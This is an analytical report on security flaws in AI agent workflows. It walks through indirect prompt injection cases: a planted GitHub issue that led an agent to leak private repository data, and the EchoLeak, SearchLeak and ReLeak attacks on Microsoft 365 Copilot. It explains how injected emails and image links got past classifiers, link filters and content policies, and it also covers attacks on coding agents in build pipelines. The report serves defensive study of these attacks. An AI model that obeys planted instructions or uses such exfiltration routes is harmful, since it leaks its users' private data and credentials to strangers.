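# Vulnerabilities in the workflows of AI agents

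## What an agent workflow is, and what makes one vulnerable

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. It reads a request, picks a tool such as a web search or a mail program, reads what the tool returns, and picks again until it has finished the task. Companies use agents to write software, sort mail and work through documents, and give them access to files, accounts and the open internet to do this work. An agent's security depends on both the code of each tool and the workflow, which is the sequence of prompts, model decisions, tool calls and stored results by which the agent carries out a task. A workflow can leak data or run an attacker's program even when every tool in it works as intended. Some security researchers now argue that analysts should examine the whole workflow as well as the individual tools.

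### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a user types a request, the harness, which is the software around the model, puts it in a prompt and adds general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the file and network permissions, and the current working directory. From this text, the model generates either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The model cannot run the function itself, so the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model then uses the result to choose its next output. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

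Some of the engineering details Bolin describes matter for security. Each new prompt contains the old one in full, so text that enters at one step is normally still there many steps later. When the prompt gets too long for the model, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter version, and anything kept in that version stays in later prompts. Every item in the prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), but the role only indicates how much weight the item should have, and the weighing happens inside the model. Codex also has a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, but it covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies. Tools that users add through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, must provide their own guardrails,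 which are checks against unsafe inputs, outputs or actions.

A trace is the record of one run, listing each tool call in order with its arguments and result. Two runs of the same request can leave different traces. As Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChainFuzzer*, the model selects the tools and fills in their arguments at run time, and a small early deviation, such as copying a different field from a search result, can change everything after it.

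### An errand with three tools

*Authenticated Workflows* (2026) uses the example of a routine office task in which an agent reads the fourth-quarter financial documents and emails a summary to a colleague. If the agent also had a notebook tool for saving its work, the trace might look like this.

| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the files in the folder "Q4" | The text of six documents joins the prompt |
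| 2 | Save a note called "Q4 summary" | The note goes into storage |
| 3 | Email the note to John | The mail server accepts the message |

Now suppose that suppliers upload their invoices to the same folder, and one invoice contains an instruction for any AI assistant to copy the summary to an outside address. If the model treats the instruction as part of its task, it emails the company's figures to that address under the user's name. The file reader still returns the file accurately, the notebook saves what it receives, and the mail program sends a well-formed message from an authorized account.

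Analysts call the folder a source, a point where material an attacker can write enters the workflow. Sending mail is a sink, an operation with serious effects, as are running code and paying money. The note is a carrier, which holds material that one step leaves and a later step reads. Wu and colleagues distinguish direct dependencies, where a tool takes its argument straight from an earlier tool's output (a search returns an address and a download tool fetches it), from indirect ones, which run through a carrier such as a file, a database record or a cache. Carriers make the path from source to sink harder to follow because a later step may read the material days after it was written, in another run, when the invoice itself is no longer in the prompt.

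A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parties or stages that deserve different degrees of trust. *Authenticated Workflows* identifies four in an agent workflow: the prompt, tool calls, data from document stores, and the accumulated context. It says that systems tend to trust all four without checking them. It uses these boundaries to explain an attack on OpenAI's Atlas browser, in which instructions planted in data steered the model into tool calls that sent out credentials, and the context recorded all of it as normal execution.

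The last term is the handoff, in which one stage passes a result, or a judgement that something is safe, to another stage that acts on it. Suppose a scanner on the upload page correctly finds no viruses in the invoices, so the agent's designers treat the folder as clean. They are then also relying on the scanner to rule out instructions in the text, which it didn't check for.

### Defects, patches and where they stop fitting

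Software security has a standard routine for handling flaws. Someone finds a defect in a particular product, such as a web form that passes unchecked text into a database query, and reports it to the maker. The flaw gets a number in the public CVE list, which links it to a product and a range of versions. It usually also gets a severity score from 0 to 10 on the CVSS scale. The maker releases a patch, and administrators compare their installed versions with the list and update. This routine depends on the flaw being a component defect, one that somebody can find and fix within a single piece of software.

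It is hard to say which product and version a vulnerability entry for the invoice errand would list. In a conventional program, a developer writes the route from the folder to the mail server, and a reviewer can read it in the code. In an agent, the model chooses the route at run time. Testing each tool separately with hostile input reveals nothing wrong, and a tester who repeats the whole errand may get a different sequence of tool calls and miss the leak. Changing a tool's description or the model version can open or close the route even when the code of every tool stays the same.

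The other difficulty is that the model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the input apart so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour their instructions, or mark the passages that are only data, but the underlying technology still does not distinguish between the two. David C concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully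 mitigate prompt injection in the way that programmers can mitigate SQL injection. This is an experienced practitioner's forecast based on how current models work, rather than a proof.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) contrasts agents with cloud services, which check at each interface who is calling and whether the request has the right form. An agent's effective permissions depend largely on the text of its system prompt and the conversation so far, so anyone who can add to that text can change them. The survey overstates the case when it says that the attack surface is the meaning of data and not its origin or format. A rule that nothing from a supplier's file may determine the recipient of an email works on origin alone, provided that the system keeps provenance, a verifiable record of who or what produced each piece of data.

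A designer also cannot forbid outside text from influencing the agent. An agent learns to use a tool from its documentation, so that documentation has to change the agent's behaviour. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) therefore treats separating harmful influence from useful influence as an open problem, comparable to the problem posed by programs that load new code while running.

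Repairs also differ from ordinary software patches. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026), a fix after an incident may involve prompts, safety policies, retrieval filters, memory entries, model versions, or tool permissions. Some incidents call for quarantining a memory. An instruction to delete one stored note from one customer's agent doesn't fit naturally in a list of affected versions. But agent frameworks can have missing checks like any other program, and a CVE and a patch are still the right response to those.

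### Older ideas behind the subject

Writers disagree about how new the security problems of agents are. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls them fundamentally different from those of traditional software. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues, in effect, that computer scientists have long studied how to build secure systems from unreliable components, and that the model is another such component. The precedents favour the second view as far as the structure of the attacks is concerned.

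The closest of them concerns a compiler. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy describes as nearly true, from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The billing file was in the same directory. A user learned its name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

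Hardy looked for faulty code but found none. Checking file names for the directory would not have worked, because the directory's name did not exist when programmers wrote the output routine, and some users might have good reason to write there. The code had been correct until somebody added the licence. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who had licensed it, and could not indicate which authority it was using for a given write. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are tokens that both designate a file and grant access to it. With them, the compiler could put debugging output only where the user was entitled to put it.

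Natanzi and Tang call the confused deputy the most dangerous pattern in agent security. The user delegates authority to the agent, which then reads an attacker's text that leads it to use that authority for the attacker's goal. David C describes the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" because, in his view, engineers cannot repair it as they could repair Hardy's compiler. Hardy's remedy still helps somewhat when applied to the tools around the model. If an agent's mail tool can reach only John, the agent cannot copy in anyone else, whatever the invoice contains.

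The terms "source" and "sink" come from taint tracking. An analysis program marks data from outside as tainted, follows the mark through each assignment and function call, and raises an alarm if marked data reaches a dangerous operation without being checked. In an agent, the data passes through the model on the way. Ordinary code shows whether a variable derives from tainted input, but a model's output can depend on anything in its prompt, so a strict tracker must mark everything the model writes after it has read one untrusted document. In the errand, that includes the summary the user wants sent. Information-flow control, which labels data by origin and permitted readers and blocks operations that would break rules on those labels, has the same problem.

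Business-logic flaws in web applications are another precedent. For example, a customer of an online shop fills the basket until it qualifies for a discount, applies the discount, then removes most of the goods and pays the reduced price for the rest. Every page validated its input, but nobody had written down the rule that the final basket must qualify for the discount. Automated scanners tend to miss these flaws because they look for malformed requests, and an honest customer could have sent each request in this sequence.

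None of these precedents contains a component that follows instructions found in the material it processes. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and at first suggested a user typing an attack into a chatbot. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that the instructions can also come from a third party. The researchers planted prompts in material that an application was likely to retrieve, and demonstrated the effect on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion engines and on their own test applications built on GPT-4. In the Bing Chat sidebar of the Edge browser, web page text invisible to a human reader could influence the model. An attacker could also send the text by email or get users to paste it in. They named the technique indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads and the model then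 follows them. They argued that processing untrusted text with such a model is comparable to running untrusted code. They also foresaw injections that persist in an assistant's memory and worms that spread between email assistants. Few products in early 2023 could act with as little supervision as such attacks require, and the paper demonstrated attacks without measuring how often they succeed, but its account of the mechanism has held up well.

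### A working definition

A workflow-level vulnerability is a harmful path that arises from how an agent's steps combine, and that testing each step alone may not reveal. Wu and colleagues use the term for chains of several tools. In their example, a user asks for a patch to fix a bug, and the agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they turn a stranger's text into a running program. The broader definition used here also covers paths with a single tool, where the harm comes from a faulty handoff between stages. For example, one stage may give an approval for one purpose, and another stage may use it for something else.

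Three questions help to decide whether a given case fits.

1. Did each component meet its own specification?
2. Would a patch to one component close the path?
3. Does the harm appear only when the steps combine?

SQL injection fails the test because the form handler did not do its job, a parameterised query in that handler fixes the flaw, and a tester can find it by probing the form alone. Hardy's compiler passes because the compiler and the operating system both behaved as designed, switching authorities required changing the system as well as the program that used it, and the billing file was safe until somebody combined a licence with a user-supplied file name.

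Real cases will be less clear, especially on the question about patches. Removing the mail tool would close the path in the invoice errand, but the agent could then no longer complete the errand. A change should count as a patch only if the workflow can still do its work afterwards. Limiting the tool to addresses inside the company is harder to classify. It resembles a patch because it is one change in one place, but the mail program had no defect, and the right limit depends on what else the agent can read.

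The question about specifications is hard to answer for the model. Developers train models to rank a developer's instructions above text in a document, and by that standard a model that follows instructions in an invoice has malfunctioned. Every indirect prompt injection could then count as a defect in the model, though nobody can currently fix that defect if David C is right. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that designers treat the model as an untrusted component from the start and enforce security rules in the system around it. Under that approach, the fault lies with whatever let the model's proposed action reach the mail server unchecked. The choice between these readings changes the answer for a large share of cases, so an analyst should state which one they are using.

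### How far research has moved

Several papers from 2026 describe a shift in the field towards studying how tools and agents behave in combination. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), current defences give limited assurance once several tools, agents and trust boundaries interact, and this "composability gap now defines the research frontier". Wu and colleagues criticise earlier searches for flaws in agents because they tested one tool at a time, while 302 of the 365 vulnerabilities Wu's team confirmed required several tools.

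*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a preprint under review, surveys 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, selected from 743 records screened across six databases. It sorts vulnerabilities into four layers. Perception covers what the agent takes in, including prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), and appears in 56 of the papers (66%). The "brain" layer of reasoning and planning appears in 35 (41%), and interaction with other agents and shared memory in 24 (28%). Action, which covers the misuse of tools, code injection and escape from sandboxes, appears in 4 (4.7%). The percentages add up to more than 100% because one paper can cover several layers.

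Hossain and colleagues attribute the skew largely to convenience. Anyone with access to a model's API can test a jailbreak in a single exchange, while a study of code injection needs a complete agent with realistic tools. Benchmarks for injection and jailbreaks also came earlier. They regard failures at the action layer as the most consequential and do not take the numbers as a measure of danger.

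The 4.7% figure is less reliable than it looks. The review's table of vulnerability types cites nine studies under the action layer, which would make about 11%. Also, one reviewer coded most of the papers, and a second checked only 15. The imbalance remains despite both problems. A larger problem for this question is that the review classifies each vulnerability by the component where it originates. The invoice errand starts with a planted instruction, so it would count under perception, although the damage happens at the mail server. The 66% must therefore include some work on whole paths. InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 test cases for indirect injection against tool-using agents, appears in the table under both perception and action.

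The review cannot show that researchers ignored workflows, but it is evidence against the claim that their attention had already shifted to workflows by the end of 2025. Only ten of its 85 papers focused on agents with tools, and three on agents that execute code. Old papers do not explain this result, since 62 of the 85 date from 2025. The evidence for a shift comes from after the review's cut-off, mostly from researchers who are arguing for one and have reason to describe earlier work as too narrow. Counting attacks by their full path from source to sink, and including papers from 2026, would be a better test than either the review or the later evidence.

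## Two data leaks of 2025: GitHub's MCP server and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Between 26 May and 11 June 2025, two security companies published attacks that closely resemble the invoice errand. In both, a stranger planted text where an AI assistant would read it, and the assistant then sent its user's private data to a place the stranger could see. The attack on GitHub's MCP server did not exploit a bug in the server, and it apparently never received a CVE number. The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which its finders named EchoLeak, got past four safeguards. It has a CVE entry with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and Microsoft fixed the service before the attack became public.

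### A public issue and private files

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which contain the files and their history. On a typical public repository, anyone with an account can file an issue (a bug report or a request), and anyone can read the pull requests (proposed changes to the files). Only people the owner admits can see a private repository. GitHub also publishes an MCP server that lets an agent read issues and open pull requests, for example. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, this server is an open-source tool separate from the GitHub platform, and it works with the user's own account, so the agent can also see the private repositories that account can access.

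Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner. They set up an account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories containing personal information. They then filed an issue containing planted instructions on the Pacman project. Acting as the account's owner, they used Claude 4 Opus in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, and asked it to look at the project's open issues. The model read the issues and followed the planted instructions, putting information from the private repositories into a pull request on the Pacman project. Anyone could then read about the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

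| Step | Who controlled the input | Permission used | Why the call was legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone files an issue on the public project | The attacker | Any account holder's right to file issues there | Public projects want bug reports from strangers |
| 2. The agent reads the open issues | The user, who asked for it, and the attacker, who wrote one of the issues | The user's access to the public repository | This was the task |
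| 3. The agent reads the private repositories | The attacker, through the issue | The user's access to private repositories | Owners may read their own files, and the user had connected the account |
| 4. The agent opens a pull request with the private data | The attacker, who chose the action; the private files supplied the content | The user's right to write to the public repository | Owners often propose changes to their own projects |
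| 5. The attacker reads the pull request | Nobody else's input is needed | Public access | Anyone may read a public project |

At step 3 the attacker's text starts to determine what the agent does, but the account's permissions haven't changed since step 2. This is Hardy's confused deputy, with the agent in place of the compiler. Invariant Labs uses the term "toxic agent flow" for an indirect prompt injection that sets off a harmful sequence of tool calls, and found this one with an automated scanner built to detect them. The user could trust every tool in this case, so the company distinguishes it from tool poisoning, in which the attacker has tampered with a tool.

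The attack had to get past one check, because Claude Desktop by default asks the user to confirm each tool call. An attentive owner might have wondered why a question about Pacman issues required reading a private repository. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner reply that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. That is plausible, but they give no figures, and the attack depends on users doing this. They also ran the demonstration with one model and report no success rate. They are right that any agent using the server is exposed, whatever its model, but this is little evidence of how often the attack would work.

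### Why patching the server would not do

According to Invariant Labs, the server's code had no flaw, and GitHub could not resolve the problem through server-side patches alone. The server receives a request to read a private repository, with valid credentials, but does not receive the conversation between the user and the model. It therefore cannot determine whether the owner or a stranger's issue prompted the request. It could refuse every private read that follows a public one, but then a developer could not ask an agent to fix a public bug with code from a private library. Removing instructions from issues is no easier, because a bug report is itself a request to work on the code. If a user has connected other tools to the same agent, planted text may also enter from a web page, or data may leave through a mail program, without passing through GitHub's server.

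The researchers seem to put the point a little too strongly, given their own remedy. They propose a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session, enforced by a layer between the agent and the server. A server that kept track of sessions could apply the same rule. The rule would have stopped the demonstrated attack, since the private files and the Pacman project were in different repositories. Invariant Labs says that it keeps full functionality within authorized boundaries, but this is true only for work that needs one repository. Someone who knows the workflow has to decide whether one repository is enough, so each user would have to set the rule as a policy, and GitHub could not ship it to everyone as a fix.

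Users can also narrow the agent's access before they start. The post recommends giving an agent only the repositories it needs, and adds that ordinary access tokens offer some protection but are often too rigid. The company has an interest in saying so, since the same post recommends a more flexible layer that it sells. A token limited to the Pacman project would have stopped this leak without any new product. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* described the vulnerability as having no obvious fix, which is fair for the server but too pessimistic for a user working on a single project.

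### An email that nobody had to open

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and the Office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history that the employee can see, and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Only employees can put questions to their organization's Copilot, but an outsider can get text into the prompt by emailing an employee, because the search covers the mailbox.

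Researchers at Aim Labs, Aim Security's research department, worked out how an outsider could use this. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack. The attacker sends an employee an email with no attachment or malicious program. When the employee later asks Copilot about a work matter, Copilot's search brings the email into the prompt along with internal documents. The model follows the email's instructions and writes an answer that includes an image, with sensitive data from the prompt in the image's web address. The employee's browser automatically tries to load the image, and the request carries the data to the attacker.

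"Zero-click" means that the employee need not open the email or click on anything. The employee must still use Copilot and ask something for which the search retrieves the email, so Ravia is only nearly right that the attack does not rely on any specific victim behaviour. The threat model in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), accordingly includes a victim who at least occasionally uses Copilot during normal work. Aim Labs made retrieval more likely by making one email relevant to many questions that employees are likely to ask. It found this sufficient in its tests but published no retrieval rate.

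Copilot's only output in this attack was an answer on the employee's screen, and the page that displayed the answer was the sink. Copilot had no tool for sending data out and, as Reddy and Gujral point out, could not send an email on its own. An analyst who searched Copilot's tools for dangerous ones would have missed the sink.

Microsoft had anticipated much of this and had put safeguards along the path. Each had a gap.

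| Safeguard | What it was for | The gap |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier for planted instructions | To keep prompt injections away from the model | It passed the email, which could be taken for ordinary guidance to an employee |
| A filter on links and images | To remove outside addresses from Copilot's answers | It did not recognize every valid way of writing them |
| A content security policy, which lists the sites from which a page may load material | To stop the browser contacting unknown servers | An approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request |
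| References to sources | To let the employee see what an answer drew on | The email's instructions could keep the email out of the references |

The classifier and the link filter failed, but the content security policy worked as designed. It allowed the browser to contact an approved site, and a service on that site then fetched a web address, as its developers had built it to do. Whoever approved the site had in effect relied on every service there never to pass a request on to an unapproved site. That is a faulty handoff, like the one from the virus scanner in the invoice errand.

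Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would have failed by design if Copilot had never used emails from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. They contradict this in their table of defences, where they mark restricting Copilot to internal sources by default as failing to stop a zero-click leak. They relied on public material and ran no experiments, so they tested neither claim. The argument is more convincing than the table, because an email that never enters the prompt cannot influence the answer. But the rule would make Copilot less useful, since many internal projects involve suppliers and customers, and an employee who asks where such a project stands needs their emails.

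Aim Labs reported the attack to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft completed the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The number CVE-2025-32711 was reserved on 9 April and the CVE record was published on 11 June, according to the full copy of the record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Microsoft said in its advisory, copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), that it had already fully mitigated the vulnerability, that users didn't need to take any action, and that it had published the entry for transparency. The advisory lists no exploitation, and Aim Labs knew of no affected customers.

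Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3, which counts as critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, which counts as high. Both ratings describe a flaw that an attacker could exploit over the network, without an account, to expose a great deal of data. Only Microsoft recorded a small effect on the integrity of data. The ratings also differ on "scope", the CVSS field for whether a flaw in one component does harm beyond the part of the system for which that component is responsible. Microsoft recorded such harm for EchoLeak, and the National Vulnerability Database did not.

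### The term "LLM scope violation"

The researchers who found the flaw thought "indirect prompt injection" was too broad a name for it. They proposed "LLM scope violation" for cases where an attacker's instructions in untrusted input make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Ravia compares the new term with the naming of buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Once engineers had a separate name for overflows on the stack, a particular region of memory, they could build a defence for that region. He also compares the model to a privileged program that a less privileged one uses to reach protected files, which is another case of the confused deputy.

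The term refers to a combination that a classifier cannot check by reading the email alone: the message came from outside the organization and requested data from inside it. The text of the EchoLeak email could pass as a note to a colleague, but this combination made it an attack. A system that tracked the provenance of both the email and the data could in principle detect the attack, however innocent the wording.

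The definition is harder to use as a rule to enforce. It has the same problem as strict taint tracking, because any outside email in the prompt may have affected how the model used an internal document. Legitimate work can also fit the definition. An employee might ask Copilot to draft a reply to a customer's question from the internal price list, and the customer's words would then determine which prices the model picks out. The employee has consented to this in general, but hardly to each price. The draft is harmless because the employee reads it before anything leaves the company, so a workable rule has to consider where the data goes as well as whose words led the model to retrieve it.

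The GitHub flow also broadly fits the definition, but it differs in how much an attacker can get. According to Ravia, EchoLeak could expose whatever was in Copilot's context: the chat history, the documents retrieved for the employee's questions, and preloaded details such as names. The employee's own activity largely determined what the context contained. In the GitHub demonstration, the private files entered the context only after the model read the issue, which led the agent to fetch them. The issue's author could therefore influence which files the agent read as well as where their contents went.

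### Willison's "lethal trifecta"

Five days after the EchoLeak disclosure, Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", offered a simpler test in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data. Willison argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into sending out the private data. He wrote for users who connect tools through MCP and may never have considered what the tools can do together.

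Willison uses the GitHub case as his example of a single MCP server that supplies all three elements: strangers' issues are the untrusted content, the private repositories are the private data, and a pull request on a public project sends data out. The pull request is easy to overlook as external communication because opening one looks like editing a project. It counts only because the project is public.

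EchoLeak also fits, but mainly in hindsight. Copilot clearly had private data and read email from strangers. But in 2024 its designers could have believed in good faith that it could not send data to an outside server, because they had filtered the links and restricted the images. Willison warns that there are almost limitless ways to send data out, and he names loading an image as one of them. His test is therefore correct about EchoLeak, but it depends on the analyst's list of those ways being complete, and Microsoft's was not. A user deciding whether to connect a tool is safer assuming that it can send data out unless somebody has shown otherwise.

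Willison's post lists similar leaks that researchers had found in more than a dozen products since April 2023, among them ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and an earlier Microsoft Copilot. This list tempers Ravia's claim that EchoLeak is the first practical attack on an application of this kind that criminals could use as a weapon. EchoLeak differed from the earlier leaks in that the victim did not have to direct the assistant to the attacker's material, and there were few limits on what could leak.

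The trifecta does not cover harm that involves no leak. Suppose that an agent reads supplier emails and can pay invoices, and a planted instruction gets it to pay the wrong account. The attacker neither needs nor receives private data. An agent that can delete files can likewise do damage after reading a single untrusted document. In a July 2025 account of its defences, Microsoft (2025) lists such "unintended actions" separately from data leaks. Its examples are an assistant that sends phishing links to the user's colleagues from the user's own address and one that runs an attacker's commands. In Willison's own example, an assistant forwards a user's password-reset emails and then deletes them, but his three conditions cover only the forwarding. The broader terms source and sink describe these harms better.

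The trifecta also tests which capabilities an agent has, not how data moves through it, so two agents with the same tools get the same result even if one asks for confirmation before every write to a public place. Willison accepts this because he distrusts partial protection. He remarks that a product that catches 95% of attacks would fail by the standards of web security. He advises users to avoid the combination altogether, and designers have since turned this idea into rules for removing one of the three conditions. Copilot users can't follow this advice and still use the product as intended, because most of its purpose is to read the mailbox and internal files together.

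### The two cases under the three questions

The GitHub case is close to a pure workflow-level vulnerability. The server, the account permissions and the pull-request page all met their specifications. The model may have too, depending, as in the invoice errand, on whether an analyst counts following planted instructions as a malfunction. No patch to a single component can prevent the leak and still let the agent read strangers' issues and work across repositories. The harm also depends on the whole combination, since the same issue does nothing to an agent with access to only one public project.

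EchoLeak is best described as a chain of component defects and one bad handoff, which became dangerous because outside email and internal files shared a prompt. Two components fell short of their specifications, and someone testing the link filter alone could have found the link formats it missed. Microsoft patched the flaw on its own servers, and customers kept their assistant. But none of the gaps leaked anything alone. For data to escape, something had to write private data into a link that the filter missed, and the browser had to pass that link to the approved service.

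EchoLeak fits awkwardly into a CVE entry. The entry lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as the product but gives no version number, because Microsoft runs the service and customers install nothing. It classifies the flaw as a failure to neutralize special elements in output that another component uses, a broad category that includes SQL injection. That description suits the unfiltered link much better than the email, which contained ordinary sentences.

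For the GitHub flow, the only statement found on the subject is in akhilesharora's *Exfil through an approved tool*, part of the documentation for Herkos, a small security project. It says the flow has no CVE, that akhilesharora could find no response from GitHub, and that a report reproducing the flow in August 2025 went stale without an official reply.

The two leaks were treated differently more because of who owned the parts than because of how the leaks were structured. Microsoft ran the mailbox, the search, the software around the model, the page that showed the answer and the service that relayed the request, so it could receive the report, change whichever part was easiest, and issue a CVE number. In the GitHub demonstration, GitHub supplied the server and Anthropic supplied the application and the model, while the user decided what to connect and whether to approve each call. Willison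 had noticed that vendors promptly fix almost all such leaks in their own products, usually by blocking the route the data takes out, but that once people combine tools themselves "there's nothing those vendors can do to protect you". A count of CVEs would include EchoLeak and miss the GitHub leak, although the GitHub leak is the clearer example of a vulnerability in a workflow.

### Changes to GitHub's server since

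GitHub (2025) announced in August that the hosted version of its MCP server now scans the inputs of all tool calls to public repositories and blocks any call that contains an exposed secret, though the user can override the block. GitHub presents this as help against prompt injection. According to its documentation, the protection covers secrets such as tokens, keys and credentials. It would have been little use in the Pacman demonstration, where the leaked items were a salary, a plan to move and descriptions of private projects. In May 2026, GitHub (2026) also made secret-scanning tools in the server generally available for repositories with its Secret Protection product.

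GitHub (2025) made a larger set of changes in December 2025. By default, it now removes invisible characters, hidden HTML and similar concealed text from issues and pull requests before they reach the model. This helps against instructions that human readers would not see, but the issue that Willison quotes in *GitHub MCP Exploited* was in visible English, which the filter is not designed to remove.

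The same release introduced Lockdown mode, which does address the original flow. It withholds issues and comments in public repositories unless their authors have push access, the right to change the repository's files. This would have kept the planted issue from reaching the model. But the user in the demonstration had asked about the project's open issues, and many issues on a public project come from people without push access, so the agent would miss much of what the user wanted. Lockdown mode is also off by default. Users can instead load only selected tools or run the server in read-only mode, which prevents the agent from opening a pull request. GitHub could therefore do more at the server than Invariant Labs acknowledged, but the firm's main point holds, because each option removes something a user may need and the user has to choose.

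Lockdown mode itself turned out to have ordinary bugs. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) describes one from June 2026. When several people used one copy of the server over the web, it ran everyone's lockdown checks with the credentials of the first person to connect. A separate entry from the security company Aikido reports faulty authorization checks that could let an attacker's text through the filter. Version 1.0.3 of the server fixed them. Both bugs are component defects in a safeguard against a workflow-level vulnerability. Each affected specific versions and could be located in the code, and the usual advisories and updates handled them without difficulty.

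### Further leaks from Copilot

Seven weeks after the EchoLeak disclosure, Microsoft described its general approach. It says it designs its systems so that a successful injection does not harm customers, rather than relying on blocking every injection. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, such as classifiers, which lower the chance of an attack, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails, such as fixed rules that block known ways of sending data out. Where neither kind is enough, Microsoft asks the user to act. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it. Microsoft also says that when somebody reports a flaw, it looks for variants.

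Researchers have continued to find new ways to extract data after known ones were blocked. In October 2025 another disclosure flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot received the same severity score of 9.3, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025). The following June, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described an attack that began when an employee clicked on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link carried instructions into Copilot's search, and the answer contained an image address with data from the mailbox. Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into harmless text only once the answer was complete, and by then the browser had already requested the image. The request went to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which was on the list of approved sites and fetched the attacker's address from its own servers. Two of the three weaknesses were of kinds familiar from web security, and Varonis stresses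 that the attack needed all three. Microsoft has patched the flaw, which it labelled critical but scored at only 6.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). The National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

The team behind EchoLeak, which joined Cato Networks when it bought Aim Security in September 2025, used AI agents in 2026 to generate and test malicious prompts against Copilot. On 3 December 2026 it published three more zero-click leaks under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that all three start with an email, as EchoLeak did, and got past Microsoft's protections against planted instructions. They differ in how the data leaves. One uses an image address that Bing fetches. Another has Copilot create a document containing a link,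 which Microsoft's background services then visit. The third runs code in a sandbox that was supposed to be cut off from the outside network. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, the researchers reported the leaks between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers.

The sandbox leak looks like a simple component defect, because a sandbox without network access should not reach the network whatever code the model runs in it. The image leak is harder to excuse, because SearchLeak had shown in June that Bing could relay data out of Copilot. Within about two months, the Cato researchers reported a path that used Bing for the same purpose. Microsoft had either missed this path in its search for variants or not yet reached it.

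## Coding agents in build pipelines: Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex

In the leaks from GitHub's server and from Copilot, someone had asked the assistant a question. Software companies also run coding agents without a user present, inside the automatic scripts that test and publish their code. In 2026 Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked three such set-ups, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran on the public repositories for their own coding agents. In each one, a stranger could take control of an agent by filing an issue. Meged presented the full attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August, after the vendors had responded with fixes.

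### An unattended agent with credentials

A build pipeline is a set of scripts that run automatically when something happens to a software project, for example to test a proposed change or publish a new version. GitHub runs them on a temporary machine called a runner. Companies have added agents to these pipelines to sort new issues, look for duplicates and review pull requests.

Strangers can file issues on a public project, and doing so may let them start such an agent and write part of its prompt. The agent needs a key to call the model and usually a GitHub token to label the issue or post a reply. The runner may also hold credentials for publishing the software. All three parts of Willison's trifecta can therefore be present even if nobody has made a mistake. A stolen token may let the attacker change code that other people install.

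Claude Desktop could prompt its user to confirm each tool call, but a pipeline runs with no user present to confirm them. The pipeline's designers have to decide in advance which commands, files and websites are acceptable, and the harness applies those decisions to requests they haven't seen.

In February 2026, an attacker used this route to compromise a Claude Code pipeline at Cline, another coding assistant, and stole the token for publishing it, according to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, a blog post citing The Hacker News. The attacker then released a version of Cline that contained an unauthorized agent and stayed available for about eight hours.

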